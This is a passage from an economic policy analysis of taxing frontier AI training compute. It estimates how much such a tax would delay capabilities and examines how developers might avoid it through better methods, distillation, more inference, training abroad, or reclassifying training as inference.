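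In 2022 the United States made research more expensive, which is closer to what a compute tax would do. Companies had been able to deduct research spending in the year they spent it. Under the new rule, according to the Journal of Accountancy, they had to spread the deduction over five years for domestic research and fifteen for foreign research, with only half a year's share allowed in the first year. A profitable company that spent $100 million on domestic research could deduct only $10 million that year. At a tax rate of 21 percent, it owed $18.9 million more that year than under the old rule, and recovered the money over the next five years.

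ITIF (2024) summarises a study of 672 American companies by Mary Cowx and colleagues. The rule applied to some companies before others because their financial years begin in different months, and the study compared the two groups. Companies that operated only in the United States cut research by 2.7 percent more than comparable companies not yet covered by the rule, or $13.2 million per company in the first year.

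The 2.7 percent cut implies a rough elasticity of 0.6 at an interest rate of 8 percent, where waiting for the deductions raises the after-tax cost of research by about 4.5 percent. At 5 percent interest, the cost rises by only 3 percent and the elasticity is 0.9. If developers responded to a compute tax in the same way, a 100 percent tax would delay training by three to five months.

The study is an uncertain guide for two reasons. Many executives expected Congress to repeal the rule before it took effect, so they had little reason to change long-term plans. (Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025.) A compute tax that developers expected to last might have a larger effect. On the other hand, the companies that cut their research included some that were short of cash, and frontier developers can raise large sums. In November 2026 Anthropic completed a public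 offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026). It had spent $9.7 billion on R&D compute in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026). At that rate of spending, a 20 percent tax would cost it about $3.9 billion a year.

A tax can deter even a company that can easily afford it. If a company expects a $1 billion training run to be worth $1.1 billion, a $200 million tax turns the expected profit into a $100 million loss. Access to capital prevents only the cuts that companies would make because they had run out of money.

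### Capacity that developers have already bought

A tax would probably have little effect at first, because developers buy computing capacity years before they use it. In its securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. About $447.5 billion of this falls by the end of 2030, and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that Anthropic owes the money even if it leaves the chips idle. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion on those terms.

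Suppose Anthropic is considering a $1 billion training run that it expects to be worth $1.1 billion, and the tax is 20 percent. If it hasn't yet bought the capacity, the run would cost $1.2 billion, so Anthropic cancels it. If it has already signed a take-or-pay contract, it owes the $1 billion whether or not it does the run. The only added expense is the $200 million tax, so the run goes ahead.

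A tax on training alone can lead a developer to cancel a training run even on chips it has already paid for, if the chips have another use. If training would earn Anthropic only $900 million after tax, and using the same chips to serve customers would earn $950 million, Anthropic would serve customers instead. A tax on all uses of the chips would not encourage this switch, because Anthropic would owe it either way.

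Anthropic does seem to have other uses for its chips. Rijo reports that in the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. A company with spare capacity would not have paid those prices. Short-term rentals are also the easiest spending to cut, and they made up more than a quarter of the $17.5 billion in operating expenses that Nolan (2026) reports for the quarter in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic also has some flexibility in its long-term commitments, because about $213.8 billion of them are in arrangements that it can end or that depend on conditions not yet met.

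Even so, much of the next year's growth is under contract. Anthropic's compute commitments had risen to $900.9 billion by 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $70.7 billion is nearly three times the annual rate at which Anthropic spent on compute for research and customers in the first half of 2026. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring, and that it plans for growth near the bottom of the likely range. A company that plans so cautiously may keep using all its contracted capacity even if a tax makes training much less profitable than it expected.

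New contracts would take account of the tax, but the data centres they pay for take time to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. At the current pace, frontier training compute grows nearly thirtyfold in that time. If a government waits until models are almost dangerous before it enacts a tax, most of the effect may therefore come after the danger has arrived. Announcing the tax early would influence contracts sooner, but it would also encourage developers to bring forward their largest training runs to avoid the tax.

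### A race for a prize

Drivers and drug companies decide how much petrol or research to buy mostly by its value to them. A frontier developer also cares how much compute its rivals have. Economists often describe such a race as a contest, using a model named after Gordon Tullock. Suppose n developers compete for a prize worth V dollars. Each buys an amount of compute x at a cost of c dollars per unit, and its chance of winning is its share of the total, X. Its expected profit is

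Vx ÷ X − cx

One more unit of compute raises the expected winnings by V(X − x) ÷ X², and the developer keeps buying until that gain is no larger than c. If all the developers are alike, each has x = X ÷ n, and total compute is

X = (n − 1)V ÷ (nc)

With five developers and a prize of $1 trillion, total spending is $800 billion. A 100 percent tax doubles the cost of compute, so the developers buy half as much and still spend $800 billion, half of which goes to the government. The elasticity is exactly 1. At today's growth rate, the tax delays training by 5.2 months.

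In this model, developers lose nothing from the tax. Before the tax, each spends $160 billion for a one-in-five chance of $1 trillion, which gives an expected profit of $40 billion. These figures stay the same after the tax because only relative compute affects who wins, and every developer cuts back by the same proportion. The companies that sell compute lose half their sales. If the model were accurate, frontier developers should be fairly relaxed about a tax that applied equally to all of them.

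The model predicts that each of n developers in a race spends n − 1 times its expected profit, which is four times as much in a five-way race and the same amount in a two-way race. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the public offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, a rough guide to the profit investors expect after costs. Anthropic's spending commitments are only about 0.6 times as large, and they include compute for serving customers. It will sign more contracts, so these commitments understate its eventual spending, but real developers still seem to spend less on the race than the model predicts.

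A likely reason is that talent, ideas and existing customers also affect who wins. If compute matters less, developers spend less on it, but the elasticity doesn't change. Doubling the cost still halves the compute, because a developer's compute still affects its odds only relative to its rivals' compute.

The size of the prize does affect the elasticity if the prize depends on what the developers build. Better models attract more customers, so the prize may grow with total compute. For example, if it grows with the square root of total compute, the elasticity is 2, and a 100 percent tax cuts compute to a quarter and causes a ten-month delay. The response could also be much weaker than in the basic model. If winning the prize requires a fixed amount of compute, half that amount is worthless, so a developer that can afford the tax will pay it and train the model on schedule.

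In the contest model, a tax slows a race even when the prize is nearly unlimited. A larger prize, V, makes developers buy more compute, but doubling the cost still halves the amount they buy. If the prize is so large that they spend every dollar they can raise, they also buy half as much when the price doubles, unless investors give them more. Some people argue that a tax can't slow such a race, and their argument is stronger when developers want more chips than anyone can make. The tax may then simply reduce what developers are willing to pay the sellers, and the same chips go on training the same models.

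### Developers with a state behind them

Governments may want powerful AI for reasons that have little to do with profit, such as military strength. These reasons make winning the race more valuable, but a state-backed developer that paid the full tax from its own budget would still cut back on compute, as other developers would. However, a government could refund the tax to a company it wanted to win, and a rival government could choose not to tax compute at all.

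Suppose two developers compete and a 100 percent tax applies to only one of them. The taxed developer cuts its compute by 56 percent, and its chance of winning falls from one-half to one-third. The untaxed developer now faces less of a threat from its rival, so it also cuts its compute, but only by 11 percent. Total compute falls by a third, but the frontier moves back by less than a month because the untaxed developer now trains the larger models. If the tax applied to both developers, the frontier would move back by five months.

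## Getting the same abilities from less taxed compute

The delay calculations so far assume that a taxed developer trains smaller models with the same methods it would have used without the tax. It could also look for methods that need less compute, hire more researchers, copy a stronger model, or give a smaller model longer to work on each problem. A tax makes each of these more profitable. If they restore a dangerous ability for much less than the tax would have cost, the government raises some money but doesn't delay that ability.

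### What higher energy prices did for invention

When an input becomes more expensive, inventors have more to gain from ways of using less of it. Economists call the result induced innovation. In the best-known measurement of it, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), David Popp counted American patents from 1970 to 1994 in eleven energy technologies, such as fuel cells and heat pumps. He found that a 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually increased patenting by about 3.5 percent, and that more than half of the effect came within five years.

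A similar response from AI developers would weaken a compute tax but not defeat it. With an elasticity of 0.35, a 100 percent tax would lead them to put 27 percent more effort into saving compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes methods about 1 percent better, since methods have improved about threefold a year while effort has grown at about the same rate. Developers with half as much compute could then achieve what would have taken 64 percent of the original amount without the extra effort. At today's pace of growth, that would shorten the delay in capability from just under three months to just under two.

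Invention would cancel the tax completely only if doubling the price of compute also doubled the effort to save it, a response nearly three times as strong as the one Popp found. AI developers may well react faster than makers of heat pumps, because they can test many ideas in days. But compute is already one of their largest expenses, so they have been trying to save it for years.

Better methods offset the tax only to the extent that the tax causes developers to invent them. If methods would improve threefold a year even without the tax, they make up for a halving of compute in about eight months. The tax still holds developers back after that, because without it they would have had the same methods and twice the compute.

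### How fast methods improve anyway

Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small pretraining runs to 2.5-fold for frontier runs and tenfold for the whole process of making a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates fourfold to eightfold from two families of Llama models, but its confidence intervals are wide, with one extending from no improvement to tenfold.

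The disagreement about how fast methods improve has only a modest effect on how long a tax delays AI capability. If compute grows fivefold a year and the elasticity is 1, a 100 percent tax delays capability by 3.3 months when methods improve 2.5-fold a year and by 2.1 months when they improve tenfold.

Many new methods also work better in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold, but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. A tax that kept training runs small would therefore make some new methods less useful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a company that trains a new model with three times as much compute as its last. Its new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3 at the new scale and 2.5 at the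 old. He guesses that the real difference is also small when companies measure their progress every few months. Over several years of slower compute growth, the lost efficiency gains could add up.

Some progress comes from work that a compute tax would barely affect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Collecting and filtering text takes some compute, but much less than training on it. Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over fully to frontier models, which also have the capacity to learn from mediocre text.

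### OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining

Figures that OpenAI's chief scientist released in November 2026 may show a much faster pace. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next fragment of a text, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. A lower loss means better predictions.

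Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means that the model's typical probability for the correct next fragment of text rose by 2 percent a year in the first period and 17 percent a year in the second.

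More compute and better methods both lower the loss, and as Raschka points out, OpenAI's chart doesn't show training FLOP. A tax on FLOP would have slowed the improvement if it came mainly from more compute, but would have missed much of it if it came mainly from better methods. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mixture, in which OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and used chips it had accumulated in the meantime. The fast pace would then partly reflect catching up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of model capabilities show no such break, and that METR has only a tentative explanation for the difference.

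The earlier, flatter part of the chart is clearer evidence about a tax. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. He attributes nearly all of that progress to training after pretraining and to models that reason before they answer. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as they appear to be, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that getting the same gain from pretraining alone would have taken about 30 times as much compute.

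A tax on pretraining alone would therefore be easy to avoid. Kaplan (2026) makes a related point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that limits based on loss don't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that Anthropic expects such limits to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. A tax on all training FLOP would also cover reinforcement learning, but not the extra computation that o3 does while answering.

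### Whether researchers can replace compute

A developer that can't afford as many experiments might hire more people to design better ones. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it for research compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 company-years of data between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

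Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity is 2.58. If that is right, doubling the price of compute relative to wages would lead a developer to use only a sixth as much compute per researcher, and people could make up for much of the loss. When they instead assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the frontier models themselves, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

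The results differ so much because a FLOP became much cheaper over the decade, while the price of an experiment near the size of a frontier model rose faster than wages. These experiments became more expensive because frontier models grew so quickly.

Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the ratio changed a lot, the frontier-experiments estimate could be, in their words, "badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories randomly vary the labour and compute they give research teams, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice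 as much of each.

AI systems that do research also use compute, so the tax's effect depends on whether it covers them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer can't avoid a tax on all R&D compute by replacing experiments with AI labour, because that labour is taxed too. But if the tax exempts internal inference, AI labour becomes cheaper relative to experiments, which gives the developer a reason to automate its research sooner.

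Automated research could also speed up until progress no longer depended on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each one-point gain in capability to raise research productivity by 15 percent. They estimate that the increase has been roughly 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and that it has been rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises the possibility that experimental compute is such a strong complement to research labour that it would hold back progress however many AI researchers a company ran. In that case, a tax on experiments would remain effective even after AI took over most of the research.

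A tax on all R&D compute slows the improvement in methods because it reduces experiments, as the previous section explained. A tax on final runs would probably speed it up, since experiments would keep their old price while discoveries that shrink final runs would become more valuable. It could divert little money to experiments, though. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so giving them up entirely would have paid for only 11 percent more experiments. Most of the effect would come from existing researchers shifting their attention to saving FLOP. Calero adds that limits on R&D compute take effect only in the medium to long term, which is one reason he would also limit individual runs.

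### What DeepSeek did with fewer chips

The closest real-world test of scarce compute was in China, where American export controls restricted developers to weaker chips. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled GPT-4o on many tests. The company estimated that the final training run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Its engineers used a design that activates only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token, did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, and wrote custom code to work around the slow connections between their H800 chips.

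Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, so V3, with 14.8 trillion tokens, needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is between a third and a fifteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, released seven months earlier. Ordinary progress of 3.5-fold a year accounts for a factor of about two over seven months. The remaining factor of 1.5 to 7 may come from the pressure of scarcity, but it could also come from talented engineers or training on other models' outputs.

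Efficient methods had let DeepSeek stay close behind the leaders, but it still needed more compute to keep improving. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, DeepSeek said that the model knew less about the world than the leading proprietary models because it had used fewer training FLOP, and that the company planned to scale up pretraining. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4, previewed in April 2026, activates 49 billion parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the same formula, it took nearly three times as much compute to train as V3.

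DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers with far more chips could use them. A taxed developer's discoveries could spread too, whether it publishes them or its employees take them to another company. Induced innovation therefore undermines a tax more when only one country imposes it, because foreign competitors get the new methods without paying the tax that prompted them.

### Copying a stronger model

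Distillation is a cheaper way to save compute if someone else has already trained a better model. The copying company needs a reasonably good model of its own to start with. It sends the stronger model many questions, throws out answers that look wrong, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but most forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models.

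In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress that month.

Suppose a company distills a model by collecting 16 million of its answers, each 2,000 tokens long. At $15 per million tokens, the answers cost $480,000. Training a model of V3's size on them takes about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which costs roughly $16,000 in chip rental. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the company owes about $7,000 in tax on that training, while the developer of the original model owes $500 million if it used as much training compute as Grok 4. No plausible tax rate on the company's own FLOP would make distillation unattractive.

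Distillation can't easily produce a model better than its source. According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. DeepSeek then used about 800,000 training examples, most of them generated with R1, to train a much smaller model from another company, which solved 72.6 percent. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the small model, it solved only 47 percent. But the paper warns that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

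Whether distillation defeats the tax therefore depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from the world's most capable model, the tax still works, because copiers have to wait for the leader's delayed model. Cheap copying may even slow the leaders further, since they earn less from a training run that rivals can imitate within months. If the danger comes from many companies having a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, the tax achieves almost nothing once one of them sells access to a model with that ability.

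A government could try to close this gap by also taxing the owner of a distilled model for the compute used to train its source. The owner of a V3-sized model distilled from one the size of Grok 4 would then owe about $500 million instead of $3.3 million. But if ten companies distilled the same source, the government would tax the original run ten more times, which makes sense only if each distilled model does as much harm as the original. It could instead tax each company for only a share of the source's compute, based on how much of the company's training text came from the source.

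Enforcing the charge would be harder than setting the share. A company that opened thousands of false accounts to collect a model's answers is unlikely to report those answers to the tax authority, and the source's developer may not know how many answers the company collected. So much AI-written text is now on the web that almost any new model learns from older ones to some extent. The charge could work for licensed copying, where both companies keep records, but the source's developer can also control that kind of copying most easily without a tax.

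### Giving a smaller model more time

A developer can also train a model less and have it use more compute on each answer. The model can reason at length, or try a problem many times and pick the best attempt. OpenAI's o1, its first reasoning model, solved 74 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83 percent, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent. The last gains took many more attempts, and the approach works best on problems where a good answer is easy to recognise.

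Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers began using more inference, more reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. These changes came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer can make up for halving a model's training compute by using two to four times as much inference. The researchers caution that their figures are out of date and combine studies of different tasks.

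Developers pay for training once but for inference with every use, so replacing some training with more inference saves money mainly on models that are used little. Halving a $1 billion training run saves $500 million without a tax and $1 billion with a 100 percent tax. If the smaller model needs twice as much inference, the developer saves money overall only if the original model's lifetime inference would have cost less than $500 million without the tax, or less than $1 billion with it. Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 alone, so a developer would rarely save money by shrinking its most popular models.

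Extra inference is easier to justify when a model works on a few very valuable problems. A military hacking unit or a company automating its own AI research may be willing to pay for four times as much inference on each. The tax would then do least to delay some of the most dangerous uses. Counting internal inference as R&D compute would cover the company's research but not the hacking unit's work, because the unit doesn't use the model to make other models.

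## Moving training abroad or calling it something else

A developer can also avoid the tax without changing its methods, by training in a country that doesn't charge it or by describing the work as something exempt. Economists call it leakage when activity leaves a country because of a tax.

### What it costs to move

A developer can train a model almost anywhere, even far from its users, because training needs chips, electricity and text, and produces a file. The parameters of DeepSeek's V3 take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send across a border in an hour and a half.

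Training costs also differ little between countries. Chips sell on a world market, and electricity is such a small part of the total that even free power would save a developer very little. A 20 percent tax could easily outweigh all other cost differences between two sites.

A developer gains by moving if the tax is higher than the extra cost of training abroad. If that extra cost is 20 percent, training stays at home under a 10 percent tax, but a 100 percent tax sends it abroad and raises the developer's costs by only 20 percent. With an elasticity of 1 and today's growth, the delay is then 1.4 months, instead of the 5.2 months if the developer stayed and paid the tax. The government collects nothing, and the extra 20 percent is a real loss because it covers duplicate buildings and poorer sites.

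Moving training abroad would be difficult for a while, for several reasons. Large data centres take years to build, and few places have a gigawatt of power to spare. A developer with take-or-pay contracts at home would have to pay for its computing twice. Training abroad may also let a foreign government obtain the weights, and American law requires a licence to export the most advanced chips to many countries. Leakage would therefore probably start small and grow as developers chose sites for their next data centres. According to ITIF, some are already looking abroad because of political resistance to data centres in the United States. Faivre and Cen warn that even a tax on data centres' electricity or water could lead companies to look for the places with the lowest rates.

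### Factories under a carbon price

Economists have studied leakage most closely in climate policy. Since 2005 the European Union's emissions trading system has required large plants to hand in a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared French manufacturers in the system with similar ones outside it. The regulated firms cut emissions by 14 percent in 2005–2007 and by 16 percent in 2008–2012, with no detectable fall in output or jobs.

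The firms mostly invested in cleaner production, and they don't seem to have cut their emissions by buying carbon-heavy parts from elsewhere. Their imports rose by an estimated 4.5 percent in the second period, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even if the true rise was 18.6 percent, the top of the margin of error, Colmer and colleagues calculate that it would explain at most a tenth of the fall in emissions per euro of value added.

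A price on pollution therefore needn't drive industry abroad, but this price was low. In 2000 the average regulated firm emitted about 82,000 tonnes and had value added of €55.6 million. At €30 a tonne, close to the highest price of the period, permits for all those emissions would have cost €2.5 million, or 4 percent of value added, and manufacturers got most of their permits free. Few firms would move a factory to avoid that cost. A training tax that delayed frontier runs by five months would have to double the price of training compute, one of a developer's largest expenses.

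### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

Bitcoin mining resembles training more closely than steelmaking does, since it also uses chips and electricity to make a product that can be sent over the internet. Miners use computers to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the first to find it earns new bitcoins. The network's hashrate is the number of guesses that all the computers make per second.

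China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. Its share of the worldwide hashrate had already fallen from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021 (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*). The worldwide hashrate dropped 38 percent in the month of the ban (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). It had almost recovered by 21 December and reached a new high in February 2022 (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance 2022, *Bitcoin mining*). America's share rose from 16.8 percent in April 2021 to 37.8 percent in January 2022. Kazakhstan's share more than doubled to 18.1 percent by August 2021, then fell to 13.2 percent after power cuts and an internet shutdown.

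Some of the mining probably never left China. The country's reported share of the world's Bitcoin mining was zero in July and August 2021 and 22 percent in September. The Cambridge Centre doubts that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. It thinks many kept mining throughout and hid their locations, so the figures for that summer are unreliable. China still had 14 percent of the world's mining in late 2025, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025).

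An outright ban in the largest mining country thus held down worldwide mining for about six months. Frontier training would move abroad more slowly. Each mining machine works alone, so a miner can restart a few hundred in any building with enough power, while a frontier run needs tens of thousands of closely linked chips. But an AI developer can plan its next site years ahead and has far more money than most miners did.

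### Chip controls and rented computers

American export controls provide the most direct evidence on training itself. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, but for four years most of those companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries. The magazine Caijing, in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("Risks are rising for Chinese companies using South-East Asian computing power", 2026), reports that a common compromise is to train abroad and run inference at home. In July 2026 a White House official alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

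Contracted data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Caijing. A New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand found that companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them, as summarised in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). Introl, a data-centre contractor, reports in *Remote Access Security Act* that Tencent arranged to use 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider. These figures don't measure how much training moved, but they show that a region can add gigawatts of capacity within three years and that a company can train in one country and serve its customers from another.

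In August 2026 an American agency began mapping these rentals (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). Chinese companies then hurried to rent more before the rules changed. Moonshot reportedly looked for capacity in Europe (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026), and *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes other companies doing the same. Announcing a training tax well in advance could cause a similar rush.

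The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by computing in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

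"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million of these units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so the threshold is about 760 such chips. At 35 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would need sixty years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

A training tax could borrow several of the rule's definitions. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, applies when a chip's use changes after the sale, and traces subsidiaries to their ultimate parent company. But the rule does little to keep American developers from training abroad. It adds licence requirements for chips going to Brazil, Malaysia and three other countries, then exempts qualifying companies with American parents if the exporter reports the shipment. An American developer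 avoiding a tax could still send its chips to Brazil, one of the refuges ITIF names, although the government would have a record of them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that restricting remote access to computing power means managing its use over time, which takes more compliance work than blocking shipments. A tax on training would require that work from the start.

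### One fuel, two tax rates

A developer that stays at home could instead report training as inference. Tax authorities have faced a similar problem with diesel. The United States charges a road tax on diesel for lorries but not on nearly identical fuel for heating or farm machinery. For years inspectors couldn't tell the two apart. In October 1993 the federal government began requiring red dye in the untaxed fuel, so that anyone who looked in a lorry's tank could see whether its owner had paid the tax.

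Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, found that sales of taxed diesel rose by 26 percent after the dye was introduced, while sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. Evidently, much of the fuel sold as heating oil had been going into lorries. The dye didn't end evasion. The working version of the paper reports that sales of kerosene and jet fuel, which carried no dye, rose after the change. It also estimates that before the dye, a 10 percent increase in the tax rate raised revenue by only 6 percent, compared with 8.5 percent if nobody had evaded. Evasion therefore grew with the tax rate, which is a bad sign for a tax that might have to double the price of compute.

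The same chip can train a model or serve customers, and compute can't be dyed the way low-tax diesel is to reveal misuse. The nearest equivalent is a record of what the chip was doing. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that the largest cloud companies already collect data on how much compute customers use and whether they use it for inference or pretraining. The tax authority would also have far fewer taxpayers to monitor than it has lorries to check for dyed diesel. A pretraining run that occupies 100,000 chips for months doesn't look much like serving customers. Reinforcement learning looks more like it, because generating attempts is the same operation as answering questions.

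If a 100 percent tax applied to R&D compute but not inference, a developer that spent $4.1 billion a year on R&D compute, as Anthropic did in 2025, would save $410 million a year by getting a tenth of it reclassified as inference.

The government could shift the burden of proof to developers by taxing all computing on large clusters of advanced chips and refunding the tax on inference that developers could show they had sold. American businesses can claim similar refunds for taxed diesel they burn off the road. Auditors could check invoices for sales to outside customers more easily than they could check what an engineer intended a computation to do. Free services leave no invoices, so the law would need some other proof that the users were real.

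### What counts as training

Even an honest developer would have trouble classifying some compute. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks what counts as one robot, and warns that a tax has a problem if nobody can identify its base. FLOP are easier to count than robots, but someone still has to decide which ones are training.

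Synthetic data is the hardest case. Producing it is technically inference, but taxing it as R&D makes sense, since a developer could otherwise shift much of its work into an exempt category. But if a model answers a customer's question this year and the developer trains on the answer next year, the computation would have happened anyway, so taxing it would do little to slow training. A workable rule might exempt answers that outside customers ask and pay for, even if the developer later trains on them, and tax those the developer generates for itself. Following the export rule's provision on changes of use would instead mean taxing an answer as soon as it enters a training set. That would discourage developers from learning from their customers, but it would also require much more record-keeping.

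Companies could also split into subsidiaries so that each gets its own threshold. The export rule's ultimate-parent test would cover these subsidiaries but not independent companies that pooled their research, so the law would also need a test based on who uses the results. If that test were broad, it might treat ordinary scientific collaboration as tax avoidance.

### Where to collect the tax

The authority may do better to collect the tax from someone other than the developer. American states collect diesel tax at different points between the refinery and the pump, and some have moved the collection point. *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and Muehlegger, 2013) found that states raised more money when they collected from distributors or their suppliers instead of from petrol stations, probably because evasion fell.

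In AI, the equivalent of the distributor is the company that sells or rents out chips. Chip sellers are few and easy to audit. But when Nvidia sells a chip, nobody knows how much training it will do, so a charge on the sale would be a tax on chips rather than on training, and most of it would fall on uses other than frontier R&D. It would also miss the chips that data centres already own. Refunds for other uses would target the tax better, but they would again require telling training from inference.

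Cloud companies at least know how many hours each customer used. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax under which cloud companies would first try to verify token counts from outside. If that failed, they would charge a rate based on average use, and they would inspect the AI company's own systems only as a last resort.

A training tax could use a similar fallback that rewarded disclosure. An H100 running at peak speed does 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so at $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP the cloud company would charge $3.56 an hour unless the customer disclosed its records. A customer whose records showed 35 percent utilisation would owe $1.25 an hour. This works less well for Google and Meta, which own data centres and would be collecting the tax from themselves. Irwin and colleagues would give such companies the same duties, but the tax authority would lose its independent source of information about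 how much compute they used.

### Taxing developers wherever they train

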